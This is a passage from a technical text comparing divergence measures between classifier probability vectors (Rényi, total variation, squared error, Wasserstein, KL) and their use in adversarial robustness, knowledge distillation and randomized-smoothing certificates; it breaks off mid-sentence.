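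Temperature scaling is not covered, because it changes the whole probability vector rather than a class drawn from it. Sharpening both vectors at τ = 0.5 raises the total variation distance between them from 0.25 to 0.42.

### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence is a family with a single adjustable parameter, the order α:

D_α(p‖q) = ln(Σ p_i^α q_i^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

The formula is undefined at α = 1, but its limit there is KL(p‖q). As α goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the largest log ratio, max ln(p_i/q_i), which depends on a single class. In the example, the divergence is 0.15 at order 1, 0.25 at order 2 and 0.44 at infinite order, where class 1 determines it. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) lists these limits and the divergence's symmetry at order ½. At that order the divergence equals −2 ln Σ√(p_i q_i), which is another function of the Hellinger distance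 and is 0.08 in the example.

Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. *Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015) derives this from the fact that ln Σ p_i^α q_i^(1−α) is a convex function of α that equals zero at α = 1. Dividing it by α − 1 gives the slope of the line from that zero to the point on the curve at α, and convexity means this slope never decreases as α rises. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that the data-processing inequality holds at every order. Rényi divergence is not bounded. Because it never decreases with the order, it is infinite at every order above 1 whenever KL(p‖q) is infinite.

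### Coherence with classification, and strength

Total variation and Rényi divergence have different merits for defining robustness. In *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that add random noise inside the network, so that the same input can receive different answers. They call such a classifier robust if small input changes rarely shift the distribution of its answers by more than a set amount. They judged possible measures of this shift on coherence with the task, strength and ease of computation.

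They consider total variation the most coherent with classification. For a classifier without randomness, it is 0 if two inputs get the same answer and 1 if they get different answers. For a random classifier, it is the smallest probability of different answers that can be achieved by coordinating the draws as above. Total variation therefore extends the question "did the answer change?" to random answers without adding a measure of how far apart two classes are.

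Pinot and colleagues call a measure strong if limiting it also limits many others. They call Rényi divergence the strongest because a small value guarantees a small total variation. Rényi divergence is also easy to calculate for Gaussian and similar noise, whereas total variation can be hard to calculate from sampled outputs alone. They can add noise at any layer because the remaining layers only process the noisy signal and so, by the data-processing inequality, cannot increase the divergence.

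A follow-up paper, *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021), derives limits on the error rate from both measures. If no allowed perturbation moves the answer distribution by more than ε in total variation, the error rate under attack is at most the ordinary error rate plus ε. This follows from the definition of total variation, which limits the change in the probability of any set of classes, including the set of all incorrect classes. When Gaussian noise is added to the input and the perturbation is as long as the noise's standard deviation, the paper's formula gives ε = 0.38.

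A bound on Rényi divergence limits the increase in error rate multiplicatively. At infinite order, a bound of ε lets an error rate R rise to at most e^ε R, so with ε = 0.5 an error rate of 5% can reach only 8.2%. A total variation bound of 0.25 would allow it to reach 30%. At order 2, however, the Rényi limit for the same ε and starting error rate is √(e^0.5 × 0.05), or about 29%, which means much of the tightness comes from the high orders.

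This ranking suits someone who wants to certify a classifier. It is less relevant to a server that receives complete class-probability vectors and can compute total variation with a few subtractions. The server also needs large scores to indicate meaningful differences, but a large Rényi divergence can come from one class that is rare in both vectors. Pinot and colleagues leave open whether other measures would be more appropriate. Their error limits assume that the classifier draws its answer at random. A classifier that always picks the most probable class can change its answer after a tiny change in the probabilities if two classes are nearly tied.

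### What the triangle inequality guarantees

The best argument for metric axioms concerns the target of adversarial training. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, observed that the usual robust error penalises a perfect model. Let P(x) be the true class probabilities for input x, Q(x) the model's prediction and B(x) the set of allowed perturbed inputs. For a measure D, they define three averages over inputs x:

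- **Usual robust error U:** the average of the maximum of D(P(x), Q(x′)) over x′ in B(x).
- **Self-consistent robust error S:** the average of the maximum of D(P(x′), Q(x′)) over x′ in B(x).
- **Constant C:** the average of the maximum of D(P(x), P(x′)) over x′ in B(x).

The usual error compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the true class probabilities at the original input, while the self-consistent error compares it with the true probabilities at the perturbed input, which may be slightly different. The constant measures how much the true probabilities change within the allowed range of perturbations, and does not depend on the model.

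Suppose the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) at x and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) at the only allowed perturbed input. Under total variation, a model that predicts the true probabilities at both inputs has a self-consistent error of 0 but a usual error of 0.25. A model that predicts (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) at both has a usual error of 0 and a self-consistent error of 0.25, so training on the usual error favours this second model even though it is wrong at the perturbed input.

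Nobody can calculate the self-consistent error on real photographs, because the true probabilities are unknown. Pang and colleagues prove that for any metric D

|U − C| ≤ S ≤ U + C

The upper bound takes three steps:

1. For any x′ in B(x), the triangle inequality gives D(P(x′), Q(x′)) ≤ D(P(x′), P(x)) + D(P(x), Q(x′)).
2. By symmetry, the first term on the right is D(P(x), P(x′)). Each term is at most its own maximum over B(x), so the maximum of the left side is at most the sum of the two maxima.
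3. Averaging over x gives S ≤ U + C.

Rearranging the same inequality gives the lower bound. Because C is constant, lowering the usual error U also lowers the upper bound on the self-consistent error. But once U falls below C, the lower bound becomes C − U, so further training that reduces U raises it.

To show this, the researchers built a problem with two classes and a single-number input, which an attacker could shift by up to 1. They chose the true probabilities so that they could calculate every quantity. They trained a small neural network on the usual error, using straight-line distance between probability vectors, for which C was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 steps. When the usual error reached about 0.12, the self-consistent error began to rise while the usual error kept falling. The network was overfitting by making its predictions smoother than the true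 probabilities.

The theorem alone does not imply a turn at exactly that point, since the lower bound is still close to zero there. The theorem's practical value also depends on C. If the true probabilities barely change within the allowed range, as one might expect for clear photographs, the two errors are almost equal and the distinction matters little. If the true probabilities change a lot, the upper bound is loose.

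KL divergence fails at step 1 because it violates the triangle inequality. Its value from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.01, 0.99) is 1.61, more than twice the sum of its values from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) and from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.01, 0.99). Pang and colleagues still recover a similar bound for KL training from an inequality between KL divergence and total variation. They also extend the theorem to squares of metrics, which include squared error and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

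### Bad disagreements and extreme ones

A common objection to bounded measures is that they cannot distinguish a bad disagreement from an extreme one. For example, suppose the reference is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the prediction is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). If the predicted probability of class 1 falls to one in a million and class 2 gains the difference, KL divergence triples from 4.4 to 13.5. Total variation rises only from 0.97 to 0.98, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.63 to 0.66, and the Fisher–Rao distance from 2.72 to 2.92.

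This result is reasonable for judging harm. If class 1 is correct and the classifier samples its answer from its predicted probabilities, its error rate rises from 99% to almost 100%, and total variation equals that increase. For a server, the cap that protects an honest participant from one confident mistake also limits the score of an attacker who corrupts only a few inputs. To detect such attacks, the server could count the inputs with a large distance as well as averaging the distances.

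The Fisher–Rao distance also loses sensitivity near the edges of the simplex, but much more slowly than total variation does. Picot and colleagues show that with two classes it is most sensitive when the gap between the logits is near zero and nearly flat when the gap is large. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.48 and a total variation of 0.23, while raising it from 5 to 6 changes it by only 0.064 and 0.004.

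The objection is more serious in training, where a confident mistake should produce a strong correction. When the target is p and the model predicts (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the gradient for the logit of class 2 is 0.78 with KL divergence, 0.13 with the Fisher–Rao distance and 0.02 with total variation. Pang and colleagues note that the logarithm in KL divergence directs training towards examples the model has not yet learned, and in their tests training generally worked better with squared metrics than with plain ones. In the example above, squaring total variation raises the gradient only to 0.03. Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance, which matches KL divergence for nearby vectors, gives 0.25. Picot and colleagues use the squared Fisher–Rao distance in their training method, which did slightly better than KL divergence on most of their tests.

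## The case for squared error, logit margins and class-similarity costs

People who use a classifier care mostly about which class it picks and how much harm a wrong pick does. KL divergence can change a lot because of tiny probabilities that never affect the pick, and total variation treats all wrong picks alike. Some researchers therefore choose a measure to suit the task. Squared error gives no extra weight to unlikely classes, the logit margin depends only on the two classes that decide the pick, and class-similarity costs count confusing a cat with a dog as a smaller change than confusing a cat with a ship.

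### Squared error and the Brier score

Squared error is symmetric, has a gradient everywhere and never exceeds 2. It is 0.18 between p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), and 0.02 between p and (0.70, 0.299, 0.001). KL divergence instead ranks the second prediction as farther from p.

It is closely linked to a score for weather forecasts that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score is the squared error between the forecast q and the corner of the class that occurs. If the classes occur with probabilities p, the average score is

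Σ(p_i − q_i)² + Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

The second sum does not depend on the forecast. It is 0.46 in the example, so the forecast (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) scores 0.64 on average and the honest forecast p scores 0.46. A score is strictly proper if only the honest forecast achieves the best average, as is the case here. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, and the part of its average that an honest forecast avoids is the KL divergence.

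Some natural-looking scores are not proper. The linear score, discussed in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), rewards a forecaster with the probability given to the class that occurs. Under p, an honest forecaster earns 0.54 on average, but one who reports (1, 0, 0) earns 0.70. Total variation has the same flaw when the targets are labels, because the distance from q to the corner of class i is 1 − q_i, which is one minus the linear score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), KL divergence is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper score. Squared error is not an f-divergence, but it also comes from a proper score, so a classifier can learn the true class frequencies from labels by minimising it.

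### Bregman divergences

Squared error and KL divergence both belong to the family of Bregman divergences. Each member comes from a strictly convex function φ:

D_φ(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q)·(p − q)

This Bregman divergence is the height of φ at p above its tangent at q. It equals squared error when φ(p) = Σp_i², and KL(p‖q) when φ is the negative entropy Σp_i ln p_i. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses this tangent interpretation to analyse the losses in adversarial training.

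Proper scores lead to Bregman divergences. For a fixed forecast q, the average penalty is a linear function of the true probabilities p. Forecasting p itself gives the lowest possible average penalty, H(p), so the linear function touches H at p = q and lies on or above it elsewhere. The function is therefore tangent to H, and the gap between them is the avoidable part of the penalty. This gap is the Bregman divergence for φ = −H. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves for two classes that proper scores lead to Bregman divergences and vice versa.

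If m is the average of several vectors, the average Bregman divergence from those vectors to any q equals their average divergence to m plus D_φ(m, q). The average divergence is therefore smallest when q = m, whichever φ is used. A server that averages its participants' predictions minimises both the total squared error and the total KL divergence from those predictions to the result.

Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, a proper score has a symmetric divergence only if it is a "kernel score". On a finite list of classes, that means squared error or a version of it that weights pairs of classes differently. Someone who wants a symmetric measure that also works with labels therefore has few other options.

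### Squared error, KL divergence and decision thresholds

With two classes, the choice between squared error and KL divergence depends on which decisions the probabilities will inform. Suppose someone takes a precaution whenever the predicted probability of an event exceeds a threshold c. A missed event costs them 1 − c and a needless precaution costs them c, which makes c the right threshold. If the prediction is q and the event happens, everyone with a threshold above q has missed it. Adding up their losses with equal weight on every threshold gives

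∫ (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2

where c runs from q to 1. This is a quarter of the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead gives −ln q, the cross-entropy. Gneiting and Raftery describe this representation, which goes back to Schervish, and it covers essentially all proper scores for two classes.

Cross-entropy gives a threshold of 0.001 about 250 times the weight it gives a threshold of 0.5. That suits a doctor screening for a rare disease, who may act differently on a probability of 0.001 than on one of 0.000001. It is harder to justify for a program that picks the more probable class, because the program only uses the threshold 0.5. Putting all the weight at 0.5 gives the zero-one score, which counts correct answers. This score is proper but not strictly proper, since any forecast that gives the truly more probable class the higher probability achieves the best average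 score.

Squared error has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how widely a change is spread. Moving 0.30 of probability from one class to a single other class gives 0.18, but spreading it evenly over 999 other classes gives only 0.09. Total variation is 0.30 in both cases. Second, squared error gives small gradients for confident mistakes. When the target is p and the prediction is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the gradient with respect to the logit of class 2 is 0.05, compared with 0.78 for KL divergence. A later section covers how this affects adversarial training.

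### KL divergence at high temperature

At high temperatures, KL divergence turns into a squared error on logits instead of probabilities. Let a_i and b_i be the logits of p and q, and let a′_i and b′_i be the centred logits, which are the logits minus their average over the K classes.

1. When τ is large, exp(a_i/τ) is close to 1 + a_i/τ, so the softened probability of class i is about (1 + a′_i/τ)/K.
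2. The two softened probabilities of class i therefore differ by about (a′_i − b′_i)/(Kτ).
3. For nearly equal vectors, KL divergence is about half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the class's probability, which is now close to 1/K. This gives

τ² KL → (1/2K) Σ(a′_i − b′_i)²

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean derived this limit in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) for logits that average zero on each input. Kim and colleagues dropped that assumption and found the extra term that amounts to centring. In *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching* (2021), Chen, Wang and Chen proved that training at very high temperature is equivalent to logit matching if the two models' logits start with equal means, because the logit gradients always sum to zero.

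The limit is 0.19 for (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) and 2.58 for (0.70, 0.299, 0.001). The second prediction is therefore about 14 times as far from p as the first, whereas under squared error on probabilities it is one-ninth as far. The term "squared error" is ambiguous unless the author says which numbers are squared. A server also cannot compute the logit version when a participant sends a probability of exactly zero, because its logit would be minus infinity.

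Whether very negative logits deserve this much weight is an empirical question. Hinton and colleagues note that ordinary training barely constrains them, so they could be mostly noise, but they may also carry useful information. In tests on MNIST, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for a small student network with 30 units in each hidden layer, while all temperatures above 8 gave similar results for students with 300 or more. For one student that Kim and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 72.90% at τ = 1 to 75.51% in the high-temperature limit, and squared error on uncentred logits gave 75.54%. When the training labels contained errors, however, KL divergence at a low temperature did better than logit matching.

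### The logit margin

An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can ignore most of the probability vector. If c is the correct class, the logit margin is

M = (largest z_i with i ≠ c) − z_c

The logit margin is positive when the input is misclassified. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the most probable wrong class's probability to the correct class's, so for p with class 1 correct it is ln(0.20/0.70) = −1.25. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.

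The margin describes one prediction and a label, and can be negative, so it is not a divergence. Subtracting the margins of two predictions does not give a divergence either, since different predictions can have the same margin. The table compares the margin with KL divergence and squared error, taking class 1 as correct. The last column gives the difference-of-logits ratio, which the next subsection defines.

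| Reference | Prediction | KL | Squared error | Margin | Logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.7777, 0.2222, 0.0001) | 0.60 | 0.017 | −1.25 → −1.25 | −0.64 → −0.14 |
| (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.009 | 0.0001 | −9.21 → −5.29 | −1 → −1 |
| (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) | (0.34, 0.36, 0.30) | 0.001 | 0.0008 | −0.06 → 0.06 | −0.31 → 0.31 |

In the first row, the probability of class 3 falls almost to zero, which makes the KL divergence large, but class 2 is no closer to becoming the predicted class. In the second row, the attacker has closed more than 40% of the gap between the top two logits, yet the KL divergence is very small. In the third row, the predicted class changes even though every measure of distance is tiny.

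The margin also keeps a usable gradient when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Multiplying all the logits of p by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but widens the gap between classes 1 and 2 to 125. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities then round to (1, 0, 0), and the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero. The margin's gradient with respect to the logits is still 1 for the highest-scoring wrong class and −1 for the correct one. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all its cross-entropy gradients were zero, so projected gradient ascent made little progress until they divided the logits by a constant.

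The margin is less useful to a server operator, who would have to treat the consensus class as correct because the public inputs have no labels. A Byzantine participant could then rearrange the probabilities of the other classes without changing its margin, as long as the highest of them kept the same ratio to the probability of the consensus class.

### Removing the scale of the logits

The margin still grows when the logits do, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt attacks that use it. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by a spread of logits:

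DLR = M / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For p, the loss is −1.25/1.95 = −0.64. A constant added to every logit cancels within each difference, and a positive constant multiplying every logit cancels in the ratio. The loss therefore has the same value at every temperature, unlike KL divergence, total variation or the margin. It lies between −1 and 0 for correctly classified inputs and is positive for misclassified ones.

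Because the denominator includes the logit of a third class, an attacker can raise the loss by suppressing a class that does not matter. If the logit of class 3 in the example falls from 0 to −1.95, the loss rises from −0.64 to −0.32, although class 2 is no closer to being predicted. Croce and Hein still see the normalisation as helpful overall, because it favours points where the top two classes are nearly tied and the third is well behind.

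An attacker who wants a particular wrong class t replaces the numerator with z_t − z_c. With the original denominator, the ratio would always be −1 when c ranks first and t third, giving no gradient, so the targeted version subtracts the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator instead. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) attacked 30 robust models in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, and the margin and the DLR loss gave robust accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

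### Wasserstein distance between classes

The margin says nothing about which wrong class wins. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account through a cost c_ij for moving one unit of probability from class i to class j. It is the lowest total cost of turning p into q:

W(p, q) = min Σ c_ij t_ij

Here t_ij ≥ 0 is the amount of probability moved from class i to class j, and t_ii is the amount that stays in class i. The t_ij must sum to p_i over all j and to q_j over all i. If the costs form a metric on the classes, W is a metric on the simplex.

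Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, with a cost of 0.2 between cat and dog, 1 between either animal and ship, and 0 for staying in place. To turn p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) into q = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25):

1. Leave in place the probability that the two vectors share, which is 0.40 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for ship.
2. Cat has 0.30 left over, while dog and ship each need 0.15.
3. Move 0.15 from cat to dog at a cost of 0.03, and 0.15 from cat to ship at a cost of 0.15. The total is 0.18.

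We can check that no plan has a lower cost by giving cat the value 0, dog 0.2 and ship 1. No two values differ by more than the cost between their classes, so every plan's cost is at least the total value it adds, which is 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.18.

The distance would be 0.06 if all 0.30 went to dog instead, and 0.30 if it all went to ship. Total variation is 0.30 in all three cases. When every cost between different classes is 1, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest amount of probability that has to move. At most min(p_i, q_i) can stay in class i, so this amount is 1 − Σ min(p_i, q_i), which is the total variation.

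Wasserstein distance needs full probability vectors as targets. When the target is the label y, all the probability must move to y, so the distance is Σ q_i c_iy. This is linear in q and rewards exaggeration in the same way as the linear score. If p is the truth, forecasting p gives an average distance of 0.236, while forecasting (1, 0, 0) gives only 0.14.

Kernel scores avoid this problem and need no search for the cheapest plan. Their divergence is −½ Σ_i Σ_j c_ij (p_i − q_i)(p_j − q_j), and it works if the costs are squared straight-line distances between points that represent the classes. Setting every cost between different classes to 2 gives squared error. With the costs in the example, moving a probability of 0.30 from cat to dog gives 0.018, and moving it from cat to ship gives 0.09. For classes with a natural order, such as mild, moderate and severe, *A Kernel Score Perspective on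 Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) lists the ranked probability score, whose divergence is the sum of squared differences between cumulative probabilities. Moving 0.30 by one grade gives 0.09, and moving it by two grades gives 0.18.

### Where the costs come from, and what happens if they are wrong

Lv, Yang and Li (2024), in *Wasserstein Distance Rivals Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Knowledge Distillation*, derived their costs from the teacher network. For each pair of classes, they calculated a similarity s between 0 and 1 from the features that the teacher's next-to-last layer produces. They set the cost to 1 − exp(−κ(1 − s)), where κ is an adjustable constant, so the cost between identical classes is 0. They also tried similarities based on the teacher's final-layer weights and on each class's average features.

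Their results suggest that the measure is practical even with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A student network reached 71.03% accuracy with ordinary KL divergence and 72.04% with Wasserstein distance. Handling the correct class separately raised these figures to up to 71.96% and 72.49%, so Wasserstein distance's advantage over the better KL method was about half a percentage point. Training with it took about 1.3 times as long per batch. Lv and colleagues added an entropy term to the minimisation to keep the calculation fast. The result is generally not zero for equal vectors, so it is not strictly a divergence. The experiments did not test the measure in an adversarial setting, because nobody manipulated the teacher's outputs or perturbed the images to mislead the student.

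Accuracy ranged from 72.02% to 72.49% across the different ways of estimating similarity. All were sensible estimates, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of badly wrong costs. The definition partly limits that effect. If the true and estimated costs both obey the triangle inequality, an optimal plan need not move more probability than the total variation, so an error of at most δ in each cost changes the distance by at most δ times the total variation. In the worked example, if the cost between cat and dog should have been 0.5, the distance would be 0.225 instead of 0.18.

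Small numerical errors are thus less worrying than costs that measure the wrong thing. Features record what looks alike to a network, and a stop sign may look like a speed-limit sign even though confusing them is dangerous. Low costs also let an attacker change the answer while keeping the distance small. In the example, (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) changes the answer from cat to dog at a distance of only 0.06, while (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) keeps the answer and has a distance of 0.10. A server with a threshold of 0.08 would flag the harmless prediction and accept the one that changes the answer. One attack on federated distillation exploits class similarities directly.

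## How the measures are related, and how much change alters the predicted class

The measures in the last three sections can rank predictions differently, but there are limits to how much they can differ. For very small changes, KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance differ only by constant factors. For larger changes, inequalities bound some measures in terms of others. Each measure also has a smallest value at which the predicted class can change, and researchers use these thresholds to prove that no small perturbation can change it.

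### Small changes and Fisher information

Let q = p + δ, where p has no zeros. The changes δ_i sum to zero because both vectors sum to 1. When they are small, the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 gives the KL divergence:

1. Write the divergence as KL(p‖q) = −Σ p_i ln(1 + δ_i/p_i).
2. Expand the logarithm to get −Σ δ_i + ½ Σ δ_i²/p_i, plus terms of third order and higher.
3. The first sum is zero, so KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ δ_i²/p_i.

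Expanding KL(q‖p) gives the same second-order approximation, so the two directions differ only in third-order and higher terms. For example, if 0.02 of probability moves from class 1 to class 2 in p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the approximate divergence is 0.00129. The exact values are 0.00123 for KL(p‖q) and 0.00126 for KL(q‖p).

By Shannon's scaling rule for smooth f-divergences, the constant is 1/8 instead of 1/2 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance.

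The sum Σ δ_i²/p_i is the squared length of a small step under the Fisher information metric, which defines the Fisher–Rao distance. It gives extra weight to changes in rare classes. For example, moving 0.01 of probability from class 1 to class 2 gives a KL divergence of about 0.0003, while moving it to the less probable class 3 gives about 0.0006.

Squared error is also quadratic but lacks these weights. It is proportional to the others only near the uniform vector, where all the weights are equal. Total variation grows linearly, so halving every δ_i halves it but divides KL divergence by four. The unsquared Hellinger distance also grows linearly, but it keeps the Fisher weights. It is 0.009 for the move to class 2 and 0.012 for the move to class 3, while total variation is 0.01 for both.

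For an attacker, the changes in probability come from changes in pixels. If η is the list of pixel changes and g_i is the gradient of ln p_i with respect to the pixels, then

KL ≈ ½ ηᵀFη, where F = Σ p_i g_i g_iᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the input. Because all smooth f-divergences share F, the same tiny perturbation of a given length changes the prediction most under each of them. This perturbation points along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction that virtual adversarial training is designed to find.

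Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, tested how well this approximation holds. They replaced the search for perturbations in TRADES with a penalty based on F and trained on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255 (about 0.031). The resulting network was more robust than an undefended one but less robust than one trained with TRADES, and it was less accurate than either on unperturbed images. Perturbations of this size may be too large for the quadratic approximation, but the result could also come from penalizing an upper bound on the quadratic term instead of the term itself.

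### Inequalities for larger changes

Pinsker's inequality limits total variation, written TV below, in terms of KL divergence:

TV² ≤ ½ KL(p‖q)

The proof reduces the problem to two classes by merging all the classes where p_i exceeds q_i into one and the rest into the other. This leaves total variation unchanged and, by the data-processing inequality, cannot increase KL divergence. It is therefore enough to compare (s, 1 − s) with (t, 1 − t), where total variation is |t − s|. The derivative with respect to t is (t − s)/(t(1 − t)) for KL divergence and 4(t − s) for 2(t − s)². Since t(1 − t) is at most ¼, KL divergence grows at least as fast as 2(t − s)² as t moves away from s.

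For p and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.30. It says nothing once KL divergence reaches 2, because the limit is then at least 1. The Hellinger distance H gives bounds that work at any size:

H² ≤ TV ≤ H√(2 − H²)

Both come from factoring |p_i − q_i| into |√p_i − √q_i| and (√p_i + √q_i). The second factor is at least as large as the first, which gives the lower bound. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the upper bound, which also equals √(1 − B²), where B = Σ√(p_i q_i). Because the logarithm is concave, ln B is at least −½ KL(p‖q). Substituting this gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

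TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(p‖q)))

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter than Pinsker's inequality when KL divergence exceeds about 1.6. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the KL divergence is 4.4 and the total variation is 0.97. Pinsker's upper bound on the total variation is 1.49, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.994. Pinot and colleagues use a pair of slightly sharper inequalities to bound total variation in terms of Rényi divergence, which give 0.991 in this example.

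A bound in the other direction needs a floor on the smallest probability in q. Since ln x is at most x − 1, KL(p‖q) is at most Σ δ_i²/q_i. Writing SE for squared error and q_min for the smallest entry of q, this completes a chain:

SE ≤ 2 TV² ≤ KL(p‖q) ≤ SE/q_min

The first inequality holds because no single |δ_i| can exceed the total variation. In the example with (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), the four values are 0.18, 0.18, 0.21 and 1.8. The last bound gets looser as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, q_min is at most 0.001, so the bound on KL divergence is at least 1,000 times the squared error.

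Without the floor, no reverse bound is possible. The vectors (0.999, 0.001) and (1, 0) have a total variation (TV) of only 0.001, but the KL divergence from the first to the second is infinite. Replacing the zero with a small enough positive number makes the divergence finite but arbitrarily large. A server that limits KL divergence therefore also limits total variation and squared error, but limiting either of these does not limit KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence always lies between ½ TV² and TV × ln 2, so limiting either it or total variation also limits the other.

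### The least divergence that can change the class

Suppose class 1 leads in p with probability a and class 2 is second with probability b. The smallest divergence at which class 1 can lose its lead occurs at a tie. If another class has overtaken class 1 at q, the straight line from p to q passes through a tie. That tie is closer to p than q is, because each divergence in the table below is zero at p and convex in q.

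| Measure | Smallest value at a tie | Nearest tie to p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | (a − b)/2 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.25 |
| Squared error | (a − b)²/2 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.125 |
| KL(p‖q) | a ln(2a/(a + b)) + b ln(2b/(a + b)) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.147 |
| KL(q‖p) | −ln(1 − (√a − √b)²) | (0.441, 0.441, 0.118) | 0.164 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − √(1 − (√a − √b)²/2) | (0.446, 0.446, 0.108) | 0.039 |

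For total variation, moving probability from class 1 to class 2 narrows the gap between them by twice the amount moved, and no other move narrows it faster. The attacker therefore has to move half the gap to close it.

At the tie, both leading classes have probability t under q. KL(p‖q) then depends on q only through the cross-entropy, −(a + b) ln t − Σ p_i ln q_i, where the sum covers the remaining classes. Merging classes 1 and 2 into one class with probability 2t changes the cross-entropy only by a constant, so it is lowest when 2t = a + b and the other probabilities are the same as in p.

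The calculation for KL(q‖p) has three steps:

1. At a tie, ln a and ln b have equal weights, so replacing both a and b with their geometric mean √(ab) leaves the divergence unchanged.
2. The changed vector sums to S = 1 − a − b + 2√(ab), which equals 1 − (√a − √b)². Dividing it by S gives a class-probability vector r.
3. The divergence is then KL(q‖r) − ln S, which has its minimum of −ln S at q = r.

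Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that the threshold for KL(q‖p) is never below the one for KL(p‖q). The difference is largest for confident predictions. If p is nearly (1, 0), the nearest tie under KL(p‖q) is near (0.5, 0.5), with a divergence of about ln 2, or 0.69. The threshold for KL(q‖p) has no upper limit, because any tie gives substantial probability to a class to which p gives almost none.

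The predicted class can stay the same even when the divergence is above the threshold. The prediction (0.70, 0.299, 0.001) has a KL divergence of 0.38 from p, more than twice the threshold, but class 1 is still the most probable. Class 1 is also the most probable in (0.70, 0.30, 0), where KL(p‖q) is infinite. Unlike KL divergence, total variation has a second threshold above which the class must change. For this p it is 0.40, the largest total variation from p to any vector in which class 1 still leads or ties. Between 0.25 and 0.40, total variation alone does not determine whether the class has changed.

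In federated distillation, if the honest predictions average to p and the server averages all the predictions, a share α of Byzantine participants can move the average by at most α in total variation. So by the lower threshold, a share below 25% cannot change the predicted class on that input. The exact limit is one third, which applies when every Byzantine participant sends (0, 1, 0).

### From thresholds to guarantees

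Randomized smoothing uses these thresholds to certify a classifier's answer on a given input:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and classify the result. Repeat many times and return the most frequent class. The shares of the answers form a class-probability vector p, which is different from the softmax output for any single image.
2. If an attacker moves the input by a straight-line distance L, the centre of the noise moves by L too. The KL divergence between the two distributions of noisy inputs is L²/(2σ²) in either direction.
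3. The classifier only processes the noisy inputs, so by the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two vectors of answer shares is at most L²/(2σ²).
4. If this is below the threshold T, the most frequent class cannot change. The certified radius is therefore σ√(2T).

The true shares are unknown, so the user replaces a with a lower confidence limit and b with an upper one. The guarantee then holds with a stated probability. More noise gives a larger radius for the same shares, but it makes the classifier less accurate and usually narrows the gap between a and b.

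*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) derived a certificate of this kind from Rényi divergence. At order α, the threshold for D_α(q‖p) is −ln(1 − a − b + 2M), where M = ((a^(1−α) + b^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)). The divergence between the noise distributions is αL²/(2σ²), and the user picks the order that gives the largest radius. For Laplace noise of scale λ, the paper certified a limit of −λ ln(1 − a + b) on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. This limit cannot be improved when there are two classes.

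Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter soon found the best possible radius for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It is

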